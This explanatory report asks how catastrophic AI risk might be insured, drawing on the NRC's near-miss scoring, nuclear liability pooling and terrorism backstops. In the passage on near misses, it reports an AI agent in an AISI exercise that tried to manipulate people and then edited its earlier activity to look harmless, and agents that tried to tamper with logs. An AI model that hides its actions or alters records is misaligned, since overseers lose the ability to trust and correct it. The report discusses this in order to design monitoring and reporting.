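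1. Plant operators file reports on equipment failures, emergency shutdowns and similar events, as the law requires.
2. Reviewers compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and discard about 85% of them.
3. An analyst takes the NRC's risk model of that particular plant and changes it to reflect what had failed or was out of service.
4. The model calculates the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.
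5. Other analysts review the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment if the event counts as a precursor.

Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test. The analyst finds that it wouldn't have worked at any time since its last successful test, and that the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five of those days. If the plant loses outside power once in 33 years on average, the chance of losing it during those five days was about 0.04%. If that loss of power would have had a 5% chance of causing core damage, the event scores about 2 in 100,000. (The probabilities are invented.) The NRC usually calls an event a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand.

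| Plant and year | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables that controlled safety systems | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | An instrument failure cut off the main water supply to the steam generators and misled the operators | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, December 1977 | Both emergency water pumps failed in a test | 3% |
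| Davis-Besse, 2002 | The lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated, and backup cooling might have failed too | 0.6% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |

The last of these events had the lowest score, but 18 months later a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that time the core partly melted. Even a near miss with a low score can show how a later accident will happen.

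Adding the scores gives an expected number of accidents. For 1975 to 1979, the NRC lists 26 significant precursors, whose scores add up to 0.88. American reactors had one core damage accident in those years, at Three Mile Island, which the list excludes. The match is encouraging but proves little, because an expected number of 0.3 would still have given about a 26% chance of at least one accident, and the NRC calculated the scores afterwards. Before March 1979, an insurer that looked only at core damage accidents would have learned nothing from the precursors.

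Two events, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, account for about 80% of the 0.88 total. More recently, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found 74 precursors over ten years, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An AI reporting system that caught the two worst incidents but missed 70 minor ones would be much more useful to an insurer than one that did the reverse.

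### What an AI version would need

An analyst could score AISI's most serious incident in the same way, by asking what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the reviewer would accept the malicious code, a 20% chance that thousands of companies would then install it before anyone noticed, and a 10% chance that the damage would then exceed $400 million. The incident would score 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1%, which is the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. Ten such incidents a year would imply a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and, if the developer were always liable, a pure premium of $3 million on the $300 million policy.

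The NRC can estimate its probabilities from records of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable records for the people and software that could stop an agent from causing a disaster. The probabilities may also depend on each other. If code good enough to deceive an experienced reviewer would deceive most users too, the true figure could be 80% instead of 20%, and the score would be four times as high. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

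Each nuclear plant has its own risk model, so an AI programme would need one for each type of deployment, listing what the agent can access and which safeguards limit it. The programme would also need to define the disaster. Reactor models use core damage, regardless of who is harmed. An insurer might use a loss of more than $100 million for which the developer is liable.

Investigators would then have to find out what the agent might have done in slightly different circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and the developer may have released another model by then. The nuclear plants the NRC regulates change slowly. The NRC found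 no new ways for components to fail in its ten-year review, but AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

Unlike a broken pump, an AI agent can hide its failures. The agent in AISI's exercise edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. If more capable agents conceal more, the number of known near misses could fall while the danger grows. An insurer that lowered its premium after a year with few known near misses might then be making a serious mistake, unless it had monitoring that the agents couldn't alter. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

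### Getting incidents reported

A scoring programme also depends on developers reporting incidents that embarrass them. Pilots and aircraft mechanics can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) build an AI incident database on this model. It considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the others depend, because it would supply the missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are.

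Voluntary incident reports are good at revealing how things go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often catastrophes will happen or how large the losses will be. The number of reports depends on who chooses to make them, so if reports double, the insurer can't tell whether incidents have doubled or people have become more willing to report. Near misses also involve no payments from which to estimate the size of a loss. A database of these reports would be more useful for identifying scenarios that insurers hadn't considered, which their current methods do poorly.

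Compulsory reporting gives a more complete count. Illinois' 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents is useful for warning others, but three days is too short to establish the cause. Reactor operators generally have 60 days to file written reports with the NRC. An AI rule could set a short deadline for the first notice and a longer one for the findings, including the information needed to score the incident.

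The AI Incident Database is already public, and its entry on the AISI exercise includes the institute's own account and press coverage. An insurer can use such entries to write scenarios, but they don't cover incidents that nobody made public.

Insurers could make reporting a condition of cover, but Insurance Thought Leadership describes why both sides might resist. Customers worry that an insurer will use their data against them in a claim dispute, and insurers worry that somebody will sue them if they discover a weakness and do nothing. A proposal to make developers pay damages for near misses could add to the reluctance. An independent body could collect the reports and pass on only scores and anonymous descriptions, as NASA does for pilots.

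That body would also have to collect usage figures, which developers have but seldom publish in enough detail. Ten incidents in 100,000 agent tasks imply a rate a thousand times as high as ten in 100 million. An insurer would need separate figures for each model and each kind of work, because a year of safe appointment booking is poor evidence of how safely an agent will act with access to a company's servers.

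## How were nuclear accidents insured before there were any claims?

In the mid-1950s, American electricity companies were deciding whether to build nuclear reactors, and most wouldn't build them without affordable liability insurance. Insurers had no claims from commercial reactors to base a price on. They sold cover anyway, up to a fixed limit and at premiums based mostly on judgment, and the government promised to pay for part of the damage above that limit.

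### $60 million of cover for a $7 billion accident

Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), trace the arrangement to 1956, when a group of insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of liability cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. Each insurer in the pool took a fixed share of every premium and every claim, so one with a 2% share could lose at most $1.2 million on a policy. (American Nuclear Insurers, or ANI, which manages the pool today, supplied much of the report's account of insurance.)

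The pool's $60 million limit was far below the official estimate of what an accident could cost. WASH-740, a study of the worst accidents a large reactor might have, was published by the Atomic Energy Commission in 1957. It estimated property damage of up to $7 billion, more than 100 times the pool's limit. WASH-740 described such an accident as very unlikely, but nobody had the operating records to calculate the probability.

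Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It required reactor operators to buy the private cover and promised up to $500 million from the government on top of it. The Act made reactors insurable mainly by capping total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, $560 million, which was only 8% of WASH-740's worst case.

### Who would pay today

The nuclear industry now provides the second layer instead of the government. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

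| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | ANI's member insurers | First $500 million at each site |
| Premiums collected after an accident | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that the other layers may not be enough | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total |
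| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes for relief | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage to the public, ANI's members would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant.

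Reactor owners pay into this second layer only after an accident happens, so nobody has to estimate the probability of one to run it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as self-insurance by the industry. In 2019 ANI charged just $30,000 a year per reactor for administering it and for advancing money if an owner defaulted. The weakness is that victims depend on the owners' ability to pay and may wait years for the money. In 2020 an owner could owe up to $137.6 million per reactor for one accident but no more than $20.5 million of it in any year, so the full amount would have taken almost seven years to collect.

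The law requires operators to buy as much primary cover as the private market offers on reasonable terms, so the size of the primary layer also depends on how much insurers are willing to sell. When ANI decided to raise its limit from $450 million to $500 million in 2024, the NRC changed its rule to match, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). After inflation, insurers offer no more than they did at the start, when the limit was $60 million, or about $546 million in 2019 dollars. That is close to the $500 million that Trout regards as a likely ceiling for a frontier AI developer.

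### How the law made the risk easier to insure

An operator's policy also covers almost anyone else who helped cause the accident. If a faulty valve causes a radiation leak, the same policy pays whether the victims sue the plant's operator or the valve's manufacturer. Without this rule, every supplier would want its own nuclear cover, and an insurer that had sold policies to several of them could pay several times for one accident. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers also avoid covering them unintentionally.

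After a severe accident, the operator and its insurers give up most of their usual legal defences. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that nuclear material released from the plant caused their injury or damage. One federal court hears all the claims, and once payments pass 15% of the available funds, it has to approve a plan for deciding which claims to pay first. ANI values these rules because they remove much of the uncertainty about who owes what. For AI, the chance that a court would hold the developer liable is one of the numbers an insurer has to guess, as in the earlier accounting-software example.

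### What ANI charges for, and what it gives back

ANI insures reactors at only about 60 sites, so its engineers can inspect each one. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, its underwriters consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside because an accident there could harm more people and property.

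ANI then adjusts the premium for how well the plant is run. Its inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge. Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's own reports and with a safety index kept by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, even though that index is usually private. The correlation is good evidence that ANI can tell better-run plants from worse ones. It doesn't establish that the base premium is right, because ANI could rank the plants correctly and still misjudge how often they will have accidents.

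ANI sets the base premium by judgment and corrects the price later. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve that it can use only for claims and their costs. Ten years later it refunds part of that money, depending on the whole industry's claims. A site that paid $1 million in 2008 got back about $700,000 in 2018, but the refund on premiums paid in 1989 was only 16%. ANI can therefore charge a cautious price and later return part of any excess. Its members and reinsurers still keep the investment income, which provides about half of what they earn from the business.

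The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, a rate on line of 0.22%. The 6 to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout for frontier developers is roughly 27 to 45 times as high. If the whole nuclear premium paid only for losses that exhausted the limit, it would cover one every 455 years at each site. ANI expects to refund much of the premium, so it probably expects such losses to be rarer than that.

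ANI's members also increased the share of each policy's exposure that they kept, from 31% in 1998 to 66% in 2019, and passed the rest to reinsurers and to a mutual owned by nuclear companies. Trout takes this as a sign that they grew more confident in their pricing. That is plausible, but ANI's membership also fell from 58 to 23 over the same period. Many insurers merged or changed strategy, and some left because of the September 2001 attacks or the Fukushima accident, so the remaining members may always have been the more confident ones.

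### Risk models came later

Insurers wrote the first nuclear policies well before probabilistic risk assessment existed. This method uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often the plant will have an accident, and it underlies the plant models that the NRC uses to score near misses. In 1975, the Rasmussen Report used it to estimate one serious accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Insurers' premiums implied a rate of about one in 400, which proved more accurate.

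That doesn't mean the insurers had a better way to calculate the frequency, because their figure also depends on how much of the limit an average accident is assumed to use. A reactor core can melt without costing insurers close to the full limit.

Plant operators now submit these assessments to the NRC when they apply to extend their licences. One for the Fermi 2 reactor estimates that its costliest accident would happen about once in 139,000 years. At that frequency, the pure premium for a $500 million policy would be $3,600 a year, about 0.3% of the average premium for a one-reactor site. Milder accidents could also exhaust the policy and would happen more often, so $3,600 is too low. But the size of the gap suggests that ANI doesn't base its prices directly on these assessments.

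Trout cites studies of nuclear insurance to argue that insurers model the causes of accidents. In 2019, more than sixty years after its first policy, American Nuclear Insurers described underwriting judgment as "the predominant factor" in its rates. Both could be true if underwriters consult the models but decide for themselves how much to trust them.

### What the pool paid after Three Mile Island

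In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation outside the plant, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave, and within 24 hours the insurers had opened a claims office. They advanced money for food, lodging and transport and asked families to return whatever they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families.

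Lawsuits took much longer to resolve, and the last ended in 2003. The pool settled a class action over residents' economic losses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million primary limit, so other reactors' owners paid nothing. Cleaning up the plant cost another $973 million, which liability insurance doesn't cover because it was the owner's own loss. The NRC now requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance at each site.

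The accident eventually cost the pool $71 million, almost half of the roughly $146 million in premiums it had collected from 1957 to 1979. Prices rose only modestly afterwards, and the limit went up.

The accident also changed the kind of claims that insurers received. Before 1979 they had watched for lawsuits over radiation injuries, but few came. Afterwards, the publicity and a large jury award in the case of Karen Silkwood, a worker at a nuclear fuel plant, encouraged many more. A projection of legal costs from the first 22 years would have been far too low. The pool's most expensive claim was a later mass lawsuit over injuries and property damage. It cost $183 million, of which $103 million went on investigation and defence.

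### Were the premiums high enough?

For the losses that ANI actually insured, they were more than high enough.

| ANI's nuclear liability business | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Premiums collected, 1957–2017 | $2.52 billion |
| Paid to claimants by the end of 2018 | $148 million |
| Paid for investigation and legal defence by the end of 2018 | $374 million |
| Refunded to customers by 2018 | $782 million |

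Claims and their costs took 21% of premiums, or 30% of premiums minus refunds, well below the 40 to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Trout calls this successful long-term pricing of a rare and severe risk.

The record is good evidence that insurers didn't undercharge, but weak evidence that they estimated the risk of a catastrophe correctly. ANI has never paid for an American accident on the scale of Fukushima. In 2017 it added about $86 million to its reserve, and at that rate it could pay a full $450 million claim about every five years. It would have made money over six decades of small and moderate claims whether the true frequency of a catastrophe was once in 50 years or once in 500.

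With the limit, ANI also didn't have to estimate how large the worst accidents could be, so its members' profits are not evidence that the premiums would have been adequate without the limit.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to pay for damage above it. The value of that protection depends on how likely such damage is. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the costliest accident at each of several plants from the operators' risk assessments. The last column of the table below shows the damage above $16.3 billion multiplied by the accident's yearly frequency.

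| Reactor | Setting | Damage outside the plant | Estimated frequency | Expected yearly damage above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1 | Rural | $6.05 billion | Once in 324,000 years | $0 |
| Waterford 3 | Urban | $29.7 billion | Once in 532,000 years | $25,000 |
| Indian Point 2 | Urban | $42.2 billion | Once in 1.5 million years | $17,000 |
| Fermi 2 | Urban | $56.8 billion | Once in 139,000 years | $292,000 |

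On these figures, the subsidy is small. Even at Fermi 2, it would add only about a quarter to the average premium for a one-reactor site. But the figures cover only one type of accident at each plant, and they come from the same method as the Rasmussen Report, whose estimate of accident frequency was 50 times lower than the insurers'. If these figures are too low by the same factor, the protection at Fermi 2 would be worth almost $15 million a year.

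The damage could also be greater. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 12 times the American cap. That total includes replacement electricity and reputational damage, which a court might not order an operator to pay for. American regulators have also required better backup equipment since the accident. Arceneaux and colleagues don't expect an American accident on that scale, but they accept that a severe one could exceed the available funds.

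In the report by Arceneaux and colleagues, ANI, whose business is built around the Act, defends it as a balance between society's need for carbon-free power and its need for financial protection, and between private and public money. The government no longer promises to pay for accidents at large reactors. Congress has said only that it would review a disaster above the cap and take whatever action it considered necessary. Losses above the cap would fall on taxpayers if Congress voted for relief and on the victims if it didn't. ANI's defence doesn't answer the criticism, because the reactor's owner wouldn't pay for those losses in either case.

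Trout's better defence of caps in general is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a reactor's owner is worth $5 billion, unlimited liability gives the victims of a $40 billion accident at most $5 billion plus any insurance, while the present system gives them up to $16.3 billion. The pooled fund leaves victims better off, but the cap still relieves the largest owners of damages they could have paid.

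### How much of this applies to AI?

Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, presents nuclear insurance as a successful precedent for catastrophic AI risk. Two of its features carry over. There are only a few frontier developers, so an insurer could study each one closely, and a single pool could employ specialists with inside knowledge of them all. ANI, the US nuclear insurance pool, compares each reactor's record with those of all the other reactors it insures. Five insurers covering one developer each couldn't compare developers in this way.

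Having few operators helps less with the second layer. If five developers each owed $158 million after an accident, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to pay about $3 billion, quite possibly after the accident had cut its revenue.

ANI's method of setting its base premium is much harder to copy for AI. ANI can count the homes within a given distance of a reactor, but an AI model runs wherever its customers are. A flaw in the model also exists in every copy, so it could cause losses in many places at once, whereas a reactor accident in Michigan doesn't cause another in Louisiana.

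Reactors also change little over decades, so ANI can hold a premium for ten years and still learn something useful about the plant it insures. If an AI developer's premium were held as long, its refund would reflect the claims record of models it had stopped using years before. Nuclear regulators have also been cautious about new designs. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act by ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were about to deploy advanced reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), but Congress later extended it to 2065.

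ANI can also compare its inspections with those of a regulator that licenses every reactor and can order changes. An AI insurer has no comparable regulator, so it would have to collect more of the evidence itself and persuade developers to act on it.

A serious nuclear accident is fairly easy to recognise, because instruments can detect the radiation and investigators can trace it to a plant. It is harder to link an individual illness to that radiation, and people have recently filed claims for exposures as long ago as the 1960s. With AI, the cause of the accident itself may be in dispute. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the cause could be the model, the hospital's instructions or an attacker. Trout acknowledges that insurance works poorly when nobody can trace the causes or say clearly who is liable.

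A law could make the developer liable for every catastrophe involving its model, as Price-Anderson in effect does with plant operators. But a plant operator controls how its staff run the reactor. If customers can modify a model or run it on their own computers, the developer may be unable to inspect or stop the uses it would be liable for.

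## How do insurers and governments price terrorism?

In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army set off a large bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, causing hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers then decided to stop covering terrorism on commercial buildings in Britain. Primary insurers couldn't carry the risk alone, so they prepared to exclude it too. A second large bomb exploded in nearby Bishopsgate in April 1993.

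American insurers withdrew in much the same way after September 11, 2001. Until then, standard commercial policies had covered terrorism (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026), and insurers did not charge separately for it, as with silent AI cover today. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two thirds of that, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. In both countries, cover became widely available again only after the government agreed to backstop the largest losses.

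### Pool Re collects money before an attack

British insurers and the government set up Pool Re in 1993 as a mutual reinsurer, owned by the insurers that use it. Members have to offer terrorism cover to commercial property customers who want it, and they can't pass only their riskier buildings to the pool.

If the British Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, each member insurer of Pool Re pays its own losses up to a retention. Pool Re pays the rest from its reserves and its own reinsurance. If that money runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re more, which it repays from later premiums. Pool Re pays the government for this promise even in years without an attack.

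Pool Re therefore has to set its prices in advance. For most of its history it charged mainly by location, with much higher rates in central London than in the countryside. It now also shares the risk with private investors through about £2.8 billion of reinsurance, including a £100 million catastrophe bond whose investors lose money if an attack is costly enough.

### The American programme collects it afterwards

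Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, but they can choose the price and customers can decline. Suppose a truck bomb causes $5 billion of insured losses, of which one insurer owes $700 million. The programme would work as follows:

1. **Certification.** The Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, then decides whether the bombing meets the Act's definition of terrorism. The Secretary can't certify an attack that causes less than $5 million of property and casualty losses.
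2. **Trigger.** The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses for the year reach $200 million.
3. **Deductible.** Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business that the Act covers. This insurer earned $1 billion, so it pays the first $200 million.
4. **Federal share.** The government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining $500 million, or $400 million. The insurer pays the other $100 million.
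5. **Recoupment.** The government gets its money back through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. For a loss of this size it must collect 140% of what it spent, so the $400 million becomes $560 million.

The government and the insurers that have met their deductibles stop paying once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion. The government must recover its spending only up to a threshold, which is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles. The U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) puts this threshold at $58.7 billion. If insurers' own payments exceed that amount, the government can choose whether to recover what it spent above the threshold.

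In 2026 the Treasury Department asked insurers what they would owe if attackers struck data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with both physical force and a cyber attack. Their estimates totalled $14.6 billion. Insurers would pay $5.6 billion of that, private reinsurers $4.1 billion and the government $4.8 billion. Almost nine tenths of the loss would come from cyber cover, because the data centres' cloud customers would also make claims.

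The government would then have to collect about $6.8 billion in surcharges, roughly 2% of one year's premiums in the lines the Act covers. A bakery that pays $10,000 a year for such insurance would owe about $200 in all, even if it had declined terrorism cover. Like the second layer of nuclear insurance, this arrangement does not require the government to estimate the probability of an attack. It also charges the bakery and the owner of a skyscraper the same rate.

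### Where renewal stands

The American programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it by seven years. The Senate passed its own extension, to 2034, by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to agree on one version, and the bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

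The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029. It would also require the Treasury Secretary to announce within 30 days that a certification review has begun, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. The Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

A delay in renewing the programme can affect customers long before it expires. A one-year policy that starts in July 2027 would run six months past the deadline. A coalition of policyholders told the Treasury Department that when earlier renewals came late, some insurers added "springing exclusions", which would cancel terrorism cover mid-policy if the Act lapsed.

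### How modellers estimate an attack

Modelling firms released the first commercial terrorism models in 2002. AIR, which had estimated the cost of Hurricane Andrew, was one of these firms. The models have the same general structure as hurricane models, but replace the storm with an attacker who chooses where to strike.

Modellers began with lists of possible targets, such as government buildings, stadiums, bridges and office towers. They paired these with types of attack, from car bombs to nuclear devices, and used engineering studies to estimate the damage and casualties from each. They asked former intelligence and counterterrorism officials to estimate how often attacks would happen and which targets and weapons attackers would choose. AIR collected these estimates using the Delphi method. Other modellers used game theory to work out how attackers might move from guarded targets to easier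 ones.

Insurers have good reason to trust the damage estimates more than the frequency estimates. Engineers can test explosives and study past bombings, and insurers know what the buildings near a target are worth. The officials who estimate frequency have few large attacks to learn from, and the next attack depends on people who hide their plans and, unlike hurricanes, react to security measures.

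Suppose a truck bomb outside a particular tower would cost an insurer $800 million, and experts' estimates of the yearly chance range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. That range is too wide to settle the price. As in the payroll scenario, though, the insurer can still use the damage estimate to decide how much property to cover near the tower.

Terrorism rates in workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees injured at work, are based at least partly on terrorism models, according to the U.S. Treasury. State laws require this insurance to cover terrorism with no limit on the total payout. The charge for terrorism cover is lowest in Vermont, at 0.3% of the premium, and highest in the District of Columbia.

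Liability is the weakest part of the method. The Treasury Department has included liability claims in only one of its attack scenarios because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after a third party's attack. Liability made up an estimated 12% of insured losses from September 11. For a frontier developer whose model helped a terrorist, liability could be the whole loss.

### What cover costs and who buys it

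Most customers buy terrorism cover as part of a broader policy. From 2023 to 2025, insurers that charged for it added an average of 2.3 to 2.8% of the policy's premium. Policies that included it at no extra charge made up about 31% of the market by premium. Businesses that insurers consider likely targets often buy a separate terrorism policy instead.

| Cover under the federal programme, 2025 | Premium per $1 million of limit | Rate on line | Implied frequency of a full-limit loss, at a 50% loss ratio |
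|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a broader policy | $27 | 0.0027% | Once in 74,000 years |
| Separate terrorism policy | $554 | 0.055% | Once in 3,600 years |

Even separate terrorism policies cost about a quarter as much per dollar of cover as a nuclear site's liability insurance. Insurers suggested charging frontier AI developers 6 to 10% of the amount covered, which is more than 100 times the rate for those terrorism policies. A terrorist attack damages only a few of the thousands of buildings an insurer covers, whereas a developer's policy might have to pay its full limit after a single catastrophe.

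The share of policies that include terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% in 2006, and was 76% in 2025. These figures exclude workers' compensation, where terrorism cover is compulsory. But the share of insured property value with terrorism cover, measured by policy limits, fell from 75% in 2018 to 41% in 2025. Many owners of valuable property may now be going without it, or, as an advisory committee to the Treasury Department suggests, some may have moved their cover to other kinds of insurer.

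Places of worship buy terrorism cover more often than other customers and spend a larger share of their premiums on it, about 3.6% compared with 2.2% overall. The U.S. Treasury suggests the higher take-up might explain the higher cost. A simpler explanation for both is that congregations and insurers consider places of worship more likely targets.

### Does free federal cover make insurers charge too little?

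Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise to share losses, and that promise lowers customers' premiums. The broker Aon says prices for terrorism cover on property have fallen by about 80% since the programme began. But Aon sells insurance and wants the programme renewed, and fading memories of 2001 probably also helped lower prices. Workers' compensation provides more direct evidence, because the organisations that calculate expected losses take the federal share into account.

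A lower premium may still be enough for the insurer, which has to charge only for the losses it would pay itself. Its incentive to underprice depends on how much of a loss it can pass to the government, which varies greatly between kinds of insurer. In 2025 the US Treasury Department used a smaller scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey.

| Kind of insurer | Newark loss | Federal share | Ashburn loss | Federal share |
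|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger American insurers | $560 million | 0% | $4.2 billion | 26% |
| Foreign specialist insurers | $549 million | 1% | $5.6 billion | 27% |
| Captives | $408 million | 68% | $4.7 billion | 48% |

Larger American insurers would have paid for the Newark attack entirely from their own money and private reinsurance, so federal cover gave them little reason to underprice a loss of that size. But a captive may collect very little in premiums compared with the cover it provides, and its deductible is based on those premiums. A captive that collects $2 million a year from its owner has a deductible of $400,000. If it owed $500 million after a certified attack, the government would pay almost $400 million.

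Some terrorism policies have no federal support, and comparing their prices with those of supported policies is the closest thing to a test of whether that support lowers premiums. Unsupported policies cost more on average in every category of insurer. Larger American insurers, for example, charged an average of $41,629 for an unsupported policy and $18,025 for a supported one. However, the U.S. Treasury doesn't know the limits of the unsupported policies, so they may cost more because they provide more cover. The price difference is therefore consistent with a federal discount but can't be used to measure it.

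Claims can't show whether terrorism premiums are high enough either. Insurers have earned about $77 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, including $13 billion earned by captives, and there has been no certified attack in that time. The total is more than September 11 cost them. In 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $4 billion. If they expect to pay out half of that in claims, their prices allow for an attack as costly as September 11 about once every 29 years, assuming no smaller attacks and no federal help. Those prices don't look reckless, but 23 years without such an attack is too short a record to confirm that.

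### Is it enough to recognise the risk?

Before 2001, American insurers knew about terrorism but hadn't considered an attack on the scale of September 11. The London bombs had already driven reinsurers out of one market, and a truck bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993. This history fits only loosely with Trout's view that insurers fail on risks they never considered.

Trout's more favourable verdict on recognised risks needs a larger qualification. By 2002 every insurer recognised the risk of terrorism, and most excluded it. They returned when the law required them to offer cover and the government agreed to pay most of the largest losses. Private reinsurance has grown a great deal since, and in 2023 insurers other than captives had $76.6 billion of it for a single attack. But reinsurers still offer very little for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, even though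 modellers have included these in their scenarios for more than twenty years. Terrorism is therefore good evidence that insurers can price a recognised risk once someone limits their losses, but weaker evidence that they would do so unaided.

Trout's other case is pandemic cover for lost business income. American insurers had in fact recognised this risk too. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 led to claims from hotels, the Insurance Services Office introduced an exclusion in 2006 for losses caused by viruses. Insurers that used it were mostly protected when COVID-19 arrived, but they had excluded the risk without working out a price for it.

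In Britain, many policies covered businesses that had to close because of disease. Insurers had local outbreaks in mind, such as an infection that shuts one restaurant. In January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of policyholders who had closed during the national lockdown. The insurers had charged for the risk of disease but overlooked the possibility that thousands of customers would claim at once. An insurer that has priced chatbot errors one customer at a time could make the same mistake about a fault in a model that many customers share.

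Some members of Congress proposed a pandemic version of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2020, but it never became law. After a bombing in one city, the government can recoup its payments through surcharges on businesses everywhere else. That would be much harder after a pandemic, which leaves few businesses unharmed.

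## Would insurance make frontier developers safer?

Governments backed nuclear and terrorism insurance mainly so that businesses could keep building and operating. Some supporters of AI insurance also hope that an insurer with its own money at stake would push developers to take more care, much as a regulator would, and so prevent some of the accidents it covers.

Insurers have done this in other industries. American fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS reports that state and local governments still adopt its model codes as law. Car insurers funded an institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the older example of Benjamin Franklin, whose fire insurance in Philadelphia rewarded safer building. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC.)

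The standard objection is moral hazard, meaning that an insured company has less reason to prevent accidents. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes how an insured AI developer might run shallower safety tests, speed up releases of more autonomous models, and prefer safeguards that are easy to display over ones that work.

Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard and asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh it. He argues that an insurer can make a company safer only if the company was already taking too little care, for a reason the insurer could correct, and the insurer finds it worthwhile to do so. Trout completed this research before he joined AIUC, which did not fund it.

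Insurance's effect on safety also depends on liability, because a liability insurer has no reason to prevent an accident for which the developer would never owe damages. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a California policy report, warns that insurance alone is unlikely to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others.

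### Which incentives could insurance correct?

The textbook case is a judgment-proof company, one that could not pay the damages a court might award. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an extreme version in which an AI system kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, which would have no financial reason to care whether the harm were even worse. An insurer can restore part of that incentive by charging for the risk in advance.

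A safety measure that cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point would save society an expected $200 million a year. The table shows what it would save the developer, assuming the developer is fully liable and any insurance pays the first $500 million.

| Developer | No insurance | Insured, at a price that reflects its care | Insured, at a price that ignores its care |
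|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $195 million |
| Has $1 billion in assets | $10 million | $15 million | $10 million |

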